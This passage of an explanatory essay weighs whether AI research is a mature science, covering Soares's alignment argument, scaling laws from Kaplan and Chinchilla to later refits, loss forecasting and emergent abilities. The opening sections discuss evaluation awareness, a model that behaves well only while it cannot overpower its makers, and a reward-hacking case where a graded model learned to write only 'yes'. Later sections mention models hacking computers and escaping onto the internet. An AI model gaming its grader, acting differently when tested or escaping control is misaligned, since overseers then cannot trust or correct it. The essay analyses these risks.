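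Someone would therefore have to understand such a system well enough to aim it, and Soares sees three obstacles. The first is that whatever helps researchers aim a system will also help them make it more powerful, and probably sooner. The second is that without a mature science, officials cannot tell real solutions from false ones. They might be able to if several teams had proved their understanding, for instance by predicting strange failures or by hand-writing programs that do what only trained networks could do before. Soares expects officials to hear instead that one company's model rarely says bad words and that another's has not yet passed a test for deception.

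The last obstacle Soares raises is that the theory has to work the first time it really matters. If a town makes Bob its mock dictator to test whether he would make a good dictator of the country, his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army, because he knows the townspeople can still throw him out. Similarly, a model in a laboratory cannot overpower everyone, so its developers must rely on theory to predict what it would do if it could. Soares adds that even excellent theories fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics predicted a huge range of cases very well, with only a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but it would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. Soares concludes that the world should stop building more powerful AI and look for another route, and he offers "make AI a science again" only as a fallback.

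Readers replied to the post that today's weaker models already provide relevant evidence. One found it strange to say that AI became less scientific once researchers had working systems to study. The reader added that the Wright brothers improved their gliders until they had one good enough to learn steering on, rather than solving the problem in theory.

That reader also described a failure from his own work. His team trained one model using another as a grader, which answered yes-or-no questions about the first model's text. The grader was more likely to answer yes when the text contained the word "yes," so the trained model became slightly more agreeable, then put "yes" in every sentence, and finally wrote nothing else. The problem developed gradually in a harmless model, and he could describe several ways to prevent it. A defender of Soares replied that the Wrights understood flight far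 better than anyone understands language models, and compared machine learning to ancient medicine, which had only a few shallow rules of thumb.

The example of flight supports both sides. Otto Lilienthal, whose work the Wrights built on, died in a glider crash in 1896, and others continued his work. Soares is describing a failure after which nobody could continue. His own example of Newton gives his critics more support. At a tenth of the speed of light, Newton's formula for kinetic energy gives a value that is too low by less than 1%, and at half the speed of light by about 19%. Engineers who raised their speeds in steps would have noticed the error while it was still small. If AI systems gain power gradually, developers may get similar warnings.

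But a model, unlike a spacecraft, may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is a serious problem for the reply, because evidence from weaker models helps only if they behave the same way outside tests. Nguyen, who is much less gloomy than Soares, agrees that good benchmark results are not enough for alignment. He thinks alignment depends on understanding a system's objectives and whether they hold outside training.

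### Which faults more research could cure

The lack of theory reflects the field's present state. Nguyen calls the lead of performance over understanding "historically contingent" because earlier AI programs had the opposite fault. Their makers could trace every step, but the programs broke down outside narrow tasks. The scaling hypothesis needs only more careful wording, and researchers could stop treating AGI as their goal at any time. But they will probably never agree on what intelligence is, because the answer depends partly on which abilities people value. The temptation to train models towards the tests used to grade them is also likely to last, because it comes from the way people build these systems.

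Soares's objection concerns the nature of the subject, and even a mature science would not remove it entirely. Physicists faced a similar problem before the first nuclear test in 1945. Some had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and they could not find out by trying. They calculated that it would not, and they could rely on the calculation because they had a well-tested theory of how nuclei react. AI researchers have no theory that would let them make such a calculation for a system able to overpower its makers, so the missing theory matters more for alignment than for making better products.

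## How well training loss can be predicted

AI researchers can forecast a large model's pretraining loss before they train it. This is a much more modest task than predicting whether a system could overpower its makers, but these forecasts are the strongest evidence for calling the field an empirical science.

### From small runs to a forecast

A forecast starts with a recipe, which fixes the network's design, the mixture of data, and the rules for adjusting settings such as the training step size as the model grows. Researchers use the recipe to train a series of small models, called a ladder, and record the final loss of each. They choose a formula with a few adjustable constants, fit it to the recorded losses, and use it to predict the loss of the larger model they want to build. They then train that model, usually only once because of the cost, and compare its loss with the prediction.

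The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They worked at DeepMind and trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (These letters are unrelated to those in Epoch AI's capability index.) E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

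Chinchilla, the model built to test these results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. The same steps give a data term of 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding both terms to the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94.

Multiplying both figures by ten raises training compute about 100 times, from 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because compute is roughly 6 × N × D. The size term falls to 0.038, the data term to 0.086, and the loss to 1.81. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises only from about 14% to about 16%. Half of the loss above the floor remains, which is why progress by scale alone takes so much compute.

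### Dividing the compute

Compute is proportional to N × D, so a company with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training tokens, and it uses scaling laws to guide the choice.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, was then at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, and Amodei guided the project. The team trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, with no sign of the trend breaking. Their results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers roughly followed this approach. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and was trained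 on about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about three times as large. One of their methods needed no formula for the loss. They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes within each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. At every budget, the loss fell and then rose as models got larger, and the best size grew more slowly with compute than Kaplan's advice implied.

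DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The largest compute budget in the valley test was nearly 200 times smaller than Gopher's, but the researchers extrapolated from their results to predict that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on over four times the data, would do better for the same compute. Their formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for the smaller model, Chinchilla. Chinchilla did have the lower loss on every part of a standard collection of test texts, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new balance of model size and data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, and by a factor of 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

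Hoffmann and colleagues had a reasonable explanation for Kaplan's mistake, but it seems to have been mostly wrong. They argued that training algorithms take smaller steps towards the end of a run, and that Kaplan's group had planned one long run for every model and read off losses partway through, before the steps had shrunk, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reran the comparison, changing one choice at a time, and found that shrinking the steps had little effect on the best division of compute. The warm-up, the opening stretch of a run when the steps gradually get bigger, mattered more. Kaplan's was too long for small models, so they seemed to need more data than they did. Once the researchers also tuned the settings separately for each model size, their results agreed closely with Hoffmann's.

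### Reading losses off a coloured chart

Hoffmann's constants also turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had not released the losses of their 400 models, but they had published a chart in which the colour of each dot stood for a loss. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) extracted the dots from the file, turned the colours back into numbers and recovered about 240 of the runs. The same formula fitted these runs clearly better with different constants.

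The published estimates already showed signs of a problem. The best model size grows as a power of compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues had put that power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. The fitted formula also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, although Hoffmann's other two methods pointed to about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

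There were two causes. First, the program searching for the best constants stops when further changes bring almost no improvement. Hoffmann's group had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look tiny, so the search stopped too early. One of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed this. Second, the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded values in comments in the paper's source file.

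The worked example shows how much this matters:

| Constants | Floor | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The three versions differ by at most 0.05 for Chinchilla itself, but they diverge for the larger model. Hoffmann's constants predict a loss of 1.81 for it. Under the refitted constants, 1.81 is just below the floor, so no model trained to that recipe could reach it, however large. Besiroglu and colleagues give their floor a standard error of 0.03, so the two fits contradict each other a little less than this suggests. Still, they agree only within the range of the data, and developers wanted to train models beyond it.

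The refitted formula supports the advice on dividing compute. It recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann's other methods and with Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that three sets of parameter counts for Hoffmann's models disagreed by up to 15.2%, but that the choice of set hardly changed the main results. The best ratio is less certain for very large models. At 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

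### Self-correction, or laws that depend on the setup

Much of this looks like a science working properly. Kaplan's group made a claim that larger experiments could contradict, and Hoffmann's group contradicted it. Outsiders then found a mistake in the Hoffmann group's arithmetic, a co-author admitted it, and a controlled comparison traced the original disagreement to its causes. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge in the 1910s was slightly too low because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Physicists took years to move away from his result, but nobody concludes from this that the electron's charge depends on who measures it.

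The comparison makes scaling laws look better than they are, though, because their constants, unlike the electron's charge, vary with the training recipe. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their constants depended on how the software split text into tokens and had no fundamental meaning. A closer comparison is Hooke's law, which relates a spring's stretch to the force on it in direct proportion. Each spring has its own stiffness, and the law is no worse because engineers have to measure it.

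That defence covers A, B and the exponents, but not the form of the law or the floor. The form is still changing. Hoffmann's formula simply adds the penalties for too few parameters and too little data, whereas Kaplan's combines them in a more complicated way. A formula in *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both, and on one published set of runs its error in extrapolating to larger models is about a third of that of Hoffmann's formula. The floor is the only constant meant to describe something outside the recipe, namely how unpredictable a body of text is, and it is also the constant on which the 2022 and 2024 fits of the same runs differ most seriously.

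*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about the formula, the training setup and the fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to replicate them. It also varied these choices on real models and confirmed that the results were fragile. The scaling-law literature contains real corrections, but also a good deal of confusion that stricter research practices would have caught sooner.

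### Forecasts made in advance

A formula that fits past training runs is poorly tested until it forecasts a new one. The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a simpler law, L = aCᵇ + c, where C is training compute and c is the floor, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used this fit to forecast the final loss on code from its internal codebase, without using any results from the GPT-4 run. OpenAI reported that the forecast was highly accurate. Pachocki's loss figures come from the same kind of test.

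A run of that size is too expensive to adjust by trial and error, so OpenAI spent a large part of the GPT-4 project building software and training methods that behave the same way at every scale. The predictability is therefore partly an engineering achievement. I don't think this counts against it, since physicists also spend years getting an apparatus to work reliably before they trust its readings. The reporting is the weak point, because OpenAI gave no figure for the error and withheld GPT-4's size, compute and data, citing competition and safety. The chart it published shows GPT-4 on the predicted curve but gives compute only relative to GPT-4's.

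Companies rely on the method. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the report on a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active at a time, describes a "scaling-focused framework" for pretraining decisions. The best public test comes from Marin, a project that publishes its models, data and code. Its ladder, Delphi, runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and the largest model has 25 billion parameters. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast of that model's final loss beforehand, based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and the forecast came within 0.2%. For a loss near 2, that is an error of 0.004. By Hoffmann's formula, a model like Chinchilla would need about a tenth more compute to improve by that much.

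Marin's forecasts for a larger run in the summer of 2026 were less accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) froze a rival forecast on 25 August, when the run was about 4% complete, and compared both forecasts with the next 14 measurements. Marin's official law missed by 0.058 on average, while the rival, a general-purpose statistical model, missed by 0.022. However, the rival had seen five measurements from the large run. When given only the smaller runs, it missed by 0.079, which was worse than Marin's law. The run was marked as crashed on 24 September, about 15% of the way through, so neither forecast of the final loss could be checked. Losses early in a run may also be harder to forecast than final ones, but 0.058 is not a small error. By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla would need about six times the compute to lower its loss by that much.

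Marin also points out that its recipe aims for the lowest loss for a given training budget, and that a company with many customers may do better with a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run. Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter accounts only for training costs.

### How small can the small runs be?

All these methods need fairly large experiments, which few universities can pay for. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University asked how small models can be and still follow the laws. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with up to 134 million, and tested them on models with 268 million. The smallest of these models train in under an hour on a single graphics chip.

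Earlier researchers had found that laws fitted to such tiny models were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning, since badly chosen settings raise the loss. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, the losses followed no law. With 16 they still could not estimate one, and with 64 they could estimate one only imprecisely. Only with 256 did the law accurately forecast the larger models' losses. How they counted parameters, which researchers had argued about for years, made little difference.

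This is because small models are much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries a few settings at each size will therefore estimate the best loss roughly right for large models and badly for small ones, and the fitted curve will bend for reasons unrelated to scale. Warm-up and tuning at small sizes had also misled Kaplan's group.

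Long extrapolations are risky, however, even with careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues drew separate samples of 128 runs from the same experiments and fitted a law to each. The laws agreed near the data but diverged further from it, because each sample gave a different floor for the loss. The test model, with 268 million parameters, was only about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. MAI-Thinking-1 is almost 4,000 times the size of the test model.

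Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on a real design question. A transformer, the standard type of language model, contains layers that rescale the numbers passing through it to keep training stable. Designers can place these layers before each block of calculations (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm), and the field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. In the small experiments, which together used as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion parameters, pre-norm was easier to tune and had the lower loss over the sizes tested. The extrapolation to larger models was less clear, because post-norm would eventually win if each design had its own minimum loss, while pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm, partly because it did better at the sizes tested. Because the answer was already known, the experiment is a milder test of the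 method than an open question would have been.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how bad the problem with long extrapolations can be. They fitted Hoffmann's formula in the standard way to four published ladders, including Epoch AI's reconstruction of Hoffmann's runs. They then looked for other constants that matched the small runs at least as well, and compared the curves at 300 times the largest compute in each ladder. The compute that the curves required for the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Some of this came from poor fitting, since the standard search missed the best constants by 2% to 180%. But better fitting does not always help. On an artificial ladder, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend publishing the whole range of forecasts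 from good fits, and provide an algorithm that calculates it.

These results conflict less with Marin's 0.2% than they seem to. The loss curve is almost flat near its floor, so two curves can be close in loss and very far apart in compute. Researchers can often predict the loss a model will reach to within a few hundredths, but it is much harder to predict how much compute a loss of 1.85 would take. People need that second prediction to plan a data centre or estimate when a certain level of AI will arrive.

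The laws also don't cover the RL stage, and they predict loss, not ability. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmark scores as much less predictable than loss, partly because small models score near zero on hard tasks, which leaves no trend to extend. Lourie and colleagues think loss can still stand in for ability when a researcher compares two designs trained on the same data. If the data change, a lower loss may no longer mean a more able model, so small experiments are a poor guide to what to train on, one of the choices developers care about most.

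## Whether new abilities can be predicted from scale

### At what loss can a model hack computers?

In 2021 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people who forecast AI by extending loss curves couldn't say at what loss a language model would be able to hack computers and escape onto the internet. His opponent in an online discussion had plotted language models' losses on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. Branwen thought this missed what was surprising about GPT-3. He said that a model with a loss of 0.95 bits per character was a toy, one at 0.90 was largely useless and one at 0.80 was useful, and that nobody could have predicted this from the losses alone. He suspected that the curve is smooth only because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which rises steeply and then levels off.

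Branwen's challenge combines three questions: whether a given ability will appear, when it will appear, and which abilities will appear that nobody has thought to test for. He wanted to know, for example, what a model with a trillion parameters would be like. Forecasters can't answer the third question by extrapolating test scores, because the tests don't exist yet.

Gradualists, who expect AI's effects to grow without sudden breaks, answered him and his allies in the same discussion. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, said he would happily forecast benchmark scores, revenue or the jobs AI does, and doubted that the other side could. Another gradualist cited a Google chatbot study in which people's ratings of the conversation rose in nearly a straight line as the model's loss fell, and challenged the sceptics to name a jump in advance and bet on it. Someone else argued that people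 could not have predicted from the steady growth in transistor counts when the iPhone would appear, but that those who trusted the trend were right to expect something big.

These replies show that trends are useful, but they leave the question about hacking open. One participant used Go to describe what an answer would need. Go programs and human professionals are rated on the same scale, so if the programs' ratings rise steadily, a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate roughly when machines will start to beat professionals. The forecast will be right even though the wins will look sudden. For hacking, nobody had identified the level that the loss had to reach. Pachocki's figure for the OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics is a threshold of this kind, but he could identify it only once the model existed.

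Before GPT-3 appeared, gradualists had also not written down what it would be able to do. One participant argued that such forecasts would be so valuable that their absence probably meant nobody could make them.

### Sudden gains in larger models

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, including Kaplan and Amodei, also argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a large model's loss is predictable but its particular abilities are not, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than tomorrow's weather. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly without noticeably changing the average loss. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the full 175-billion-parameter model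 got 80% right.

Companies can use scaling laws to calculate the cost of a better model, which encourages them to build one, but nobody can use those laws to predict what the model will do after release. Ganguli and colleagues thought this combination was awkward for society as well as for science.

Wei, Tay and colleagues, at Google and elsewhere, gave the jumps their usual name, emergent abilities, in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper lists more than a dozen such abilities and the training compute at which each appeared. The thresholds differed between models. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. Wei and colleagues warned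 that an ability's threshold isn't fixed, because better data, for example, can lower it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" describes a case in which a lack of progress on a test was a poor guide to how larger models would do. The test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at full size, and OpenAI's researchers, who knew the model best, suspected that its design or training objective was to blame rather than its size. Google then trained PaLM, a model of much the same type, with about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it beat chance.

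### Five tokens in a row

Three researchers at Stanford University suspected that many of these jumps came from the marking. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo start from a simple model. Suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that success on one token doesn't affect the others. Under exact-match scoring, which gives credit only when every token is right, the expected score is

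accuracy = p × p × … × p = pᴸ

If p rises steadily with scale, from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score on five-token answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The first step adds 14 points and the second, which is the same size, adds 42. Longer answers make the effect stronger:

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
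| 0.7 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

On the 20-token task, a developer who tested only the first two models would see no sign of the ability. Small tests make weak abilities even harder to detect, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on most tests of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match scores jumped as the models got larger, but when the researchers scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

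They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks on which other researchers had recorded emergent abilities. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two scores, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option first. Both scores are widely used, so this alone doesn't prove that they caused the jumps. But when the researchers rescored one model family's multiple-choice answers with a smoother measure, the jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough score.

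### Does smoother marking remove the surprise?

People who use a model need whole answers. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token often won't run. Even if per-digit scores improve smoothly, a customer who tries the 0.7 model and then the 0.9 model will see a tool that mostly fails become one that mostly works.

If the probability of getting each digit right rises steadily, a developer who measures it and knows the length of the answers can calculate when whole answers will start to come out right. For tasks like arithmetic, then, the surprise partly reflects what researchers chose to record. A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had seen the same pattern on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the correct answer was already improving at model sizes whose ordinary scores were still near chance. They cautioned that this could not be used to predict the scale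 at which ordinary scores would take off, and that jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

The calculation is harder for hacking because a break-in has no single correct text to compare with, and it is unclear what getting 70% of one right would mean. Counting steps instead of tokens would give only a rough estimate, because the steps are not independent. If they were, a 20-step attack with a 0.9 chance of success at each step would work 12% of the time. An AI agent that notices a failed step and tries again will succeed more often than that, and one that misunderstands the network at the start will succeed much less often.

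Critics also doubted that the smoother scores measured the ability in question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, the measure that made the BIG-Bench jumps disappear. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that always puts 70% on option A and 10% on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02, while a model that always puts 25% on each has 0.75. The second score is much better, but neither model's answers depend on the questions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reasonably concludes that the debate depends on what a score shows about mastery of the task, as well as on whether it is smooth.

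Schaeffer later found that smoother scores were not enough to make abilities predictable from scale. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On its main example, a benchmark of science questions, the probability of the correct answer among everything the model might write rose reliably with compute for about 90% of questions. When only the probabilities of the options on offer were counted, the share fell to about 40%. It was about the same with the Brier score and lower still with accuracy.

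A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% and that of a tempting wrong one from 10% to 35%. Its loss on the right answer falls, but it now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how probable each wrong answer becomes.

By 2025 the record was mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores change with loss. It found that, after the usual transformations, the relationship closely fit a straight line only 39% of the time. Apparently harmless changes to the setup could alter the trend completely.

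### What equal loss does guarantee

Loss predicts ability better when the training data stay the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how models' loss on one body of text relates to their loss on another, including benchmark tasks. The pretraining data determined this relationship, while model size, training settings, tokenizer and even large differences in design had little effect.

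Lourie and colleagues relied on the link between loss and abilities in their small experiments on where to place the rescaling layers. When they plotted scores on several easy tasks, such as simple science questions, against loss, models with either placement fell on the same trend. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss had about the same abilities. A researcher who only wants a better model can therefore aim for a lower loss without knowing which abilities it will bring.

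This is as close as loss research has come to answering Branwen. It gives reason to expect that two models with a loss of 0.76 will be similar, but someone still has to train and test one to learn what they can do, which is what Branwen wanted to know.

The paper on the loss perspective concludes that an ability appears when pretraining loss falls to a threshold, even when the ability is measured with a smoother score. If so, a developer whose models all have losses above that threshold has no rising trend to extend. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), an early attempt to find a trend in very low scores, states that for tasks with sudden gains it only fitted curves to existing results, and that it did not test models as large as 10 billion parameters.

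### Predicting one ability from others

If loss predicts a particular ability poorly, a model's other abilities may predict it better. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tested this without training any models. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), they collected 77 public base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer built in different sizes by much the same method. They recorded each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics, programming and other skills.

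They then used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums that best capture how scores vary. One sum accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three together for about 97%. The main one is roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, which they interpret as general capability. The other two give more weight to reasoning and programming. This is some evidence against Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's doubt that language models have any general intelligence, but it isn't conclusive, since all eight scores could rise together simply because some models had far more compute.

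Within a model family, general capability rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slope varied a lot between families. Ten times the compute added 0.52 to the general score of Meta's Llama 2 models but only 0.13 to that of its older OPT models. This variation explains why compute alone is a poor predictor across companies, and why Wei and colleagues found different thresholds for the same ability.

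To predict a particular ability, Ruan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve much like the one behind Epoch AI's index, with three capabilities in place of one:

accuracy = h / (1 + e^(−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + a)))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three scores. The weights w show how much each score matters for this ability, a sets where the curve starts to climb, and h is the curve's ceiling, usually 1. The researchers normally fit these constants on the 47 weaker models, which had at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, then used them to predict the results of the 30 stronger ones.

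"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" used results from weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks it used even weaker models, so that the rise in performance would not already be visible. Depending on the task, its typical error on the stronger models was 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 points when predicting from training compute alone. It also made predictions for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. From models no better than GPT-3.5, it predicted GPT-4's average success rate on one set of agent tasks to within about 6 points.

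"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" presented its curves in May 2024. In September, the curves still predicted performance when tested on 20 newer models, including a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. This is the preregistration that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommended, and the result contradicts the claim that nobody can predict emergent abilities from weaker models.

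However, the forecast needs the stronger model's own scores on the eight benchmarks, so somebody has to train the model first. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws don't carry over directly to decisions about pretraining. To predict an ability before training, a developer would first have to predict the three scores from compute, and the slope of the line relating them depends on the training recipe. Fitting the curve also requires some weak models that do slightly better than chance. Ruan and colleagues add that benchmark questions may have leaked into some models' training data and that the method had been tried only with simple ways of prompting models. The results therefore offer little evidence about long RL training.

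The method works well for testing whether an ability will appear alongside others. A company that has just finished pretraining a model can give it eight cheap tests and use the results to estimate how it will do on an expensive one.

### What a given amount of compute buys

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) take account of what happens after pretraining by asking how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and the methods of the time. They used public leaderboard results for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves, on six benchmarks. They then fitted a curve to the score that only about one model in fifty beats at each level of compute, rather than to the best score, which a few odd results would distort.

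At 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat more than Chinchilla used, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on a harder version of MMLU and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To test whether the curve holds for later models, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period, mostly three months long, and checked it against models from the next period. If the curve still held, 98% of the new models would score below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%.

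Part of this success did not depend on compute. Across all six benchmarks, the share of new models below the S-shaped curve missed its target by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. On a second measure, which also counts how far scores lie from the line, using compute cut the error by about a fifth.

In a separate fit that allows for a model's release date, the attainable score on difficult mathematics for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On the harder version of MMLU, which relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Because this comparison holds model size fixed, most of the change in mathematics must have come from better data and training methods. Base models' scores were already close to the attainable level on the knowledge test but far below it on mathematics, which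 suggests that much of the gain in mathematics came after pretraining.

A forecast based on the early mathematics curve would have been badly wrong about the compute models needed to reach 90%. Improvements in method are therefore at least as important as scale for predicting when an ability will arrive, and scaling laws describe only scale. Zhang and colleagues expect their curves to need refitting whenever a new kind of recipe appears, and they compared periods only within the range of compute that both covered. The curves are useful to a developer estimating what to expect from an amount of compute that others have already used, but much less useful to a company about to train the largest model yet.

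### Warnings during a training run

Another approach is to study a single model as it trains. Large models sometimes gain abilities partway through training, and signs inside the network may appear first. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this idea on the induction head, the mechanism that lets a model copy repeated text. Other researchers had found that a simpler component, the previous-token head, forms before the induction head. It attends to the token immediately before the current one.

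Howe trained 30 small models on an artificial language with identical settings, varying only the random numbers that started each run. All of them gained the ability to copy repeated text, but at different times, between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. A published formula based on the settings would have given the same time for every run. Howe instead used a warning rule that triggered when the strength of the previous-token head passed a fixed threshold. The warning came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the training run, and ranked the runs almost perfectly by when the ability would appear. The best rule based on the loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

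Howe checked his warning rule for false alarms by training models that could not learn to copy, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The rule gave no false alarms. He then tried to make it fail by using a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons, and it gave a false alarm in all 10 models that could not learn to copy. When he required an early trace of copying as well as the previous-token signal, the false alarms fell back to zero.

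Forecasting a fixed gap, such as "975 steps after the alarm", also turned out to be unreliable. The gap held for a wider model and a new language, but halving either the training step size or the number of examples per step more than doubled it. Howe reviewed 80 runs and found that the alarm came after about 84% of the steps needed to reach the ability, whatever the settings. An alarm at step 5,000 would thus predict the ability at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. He fixed this range before training five new models with another step size, and all five fell inside it.

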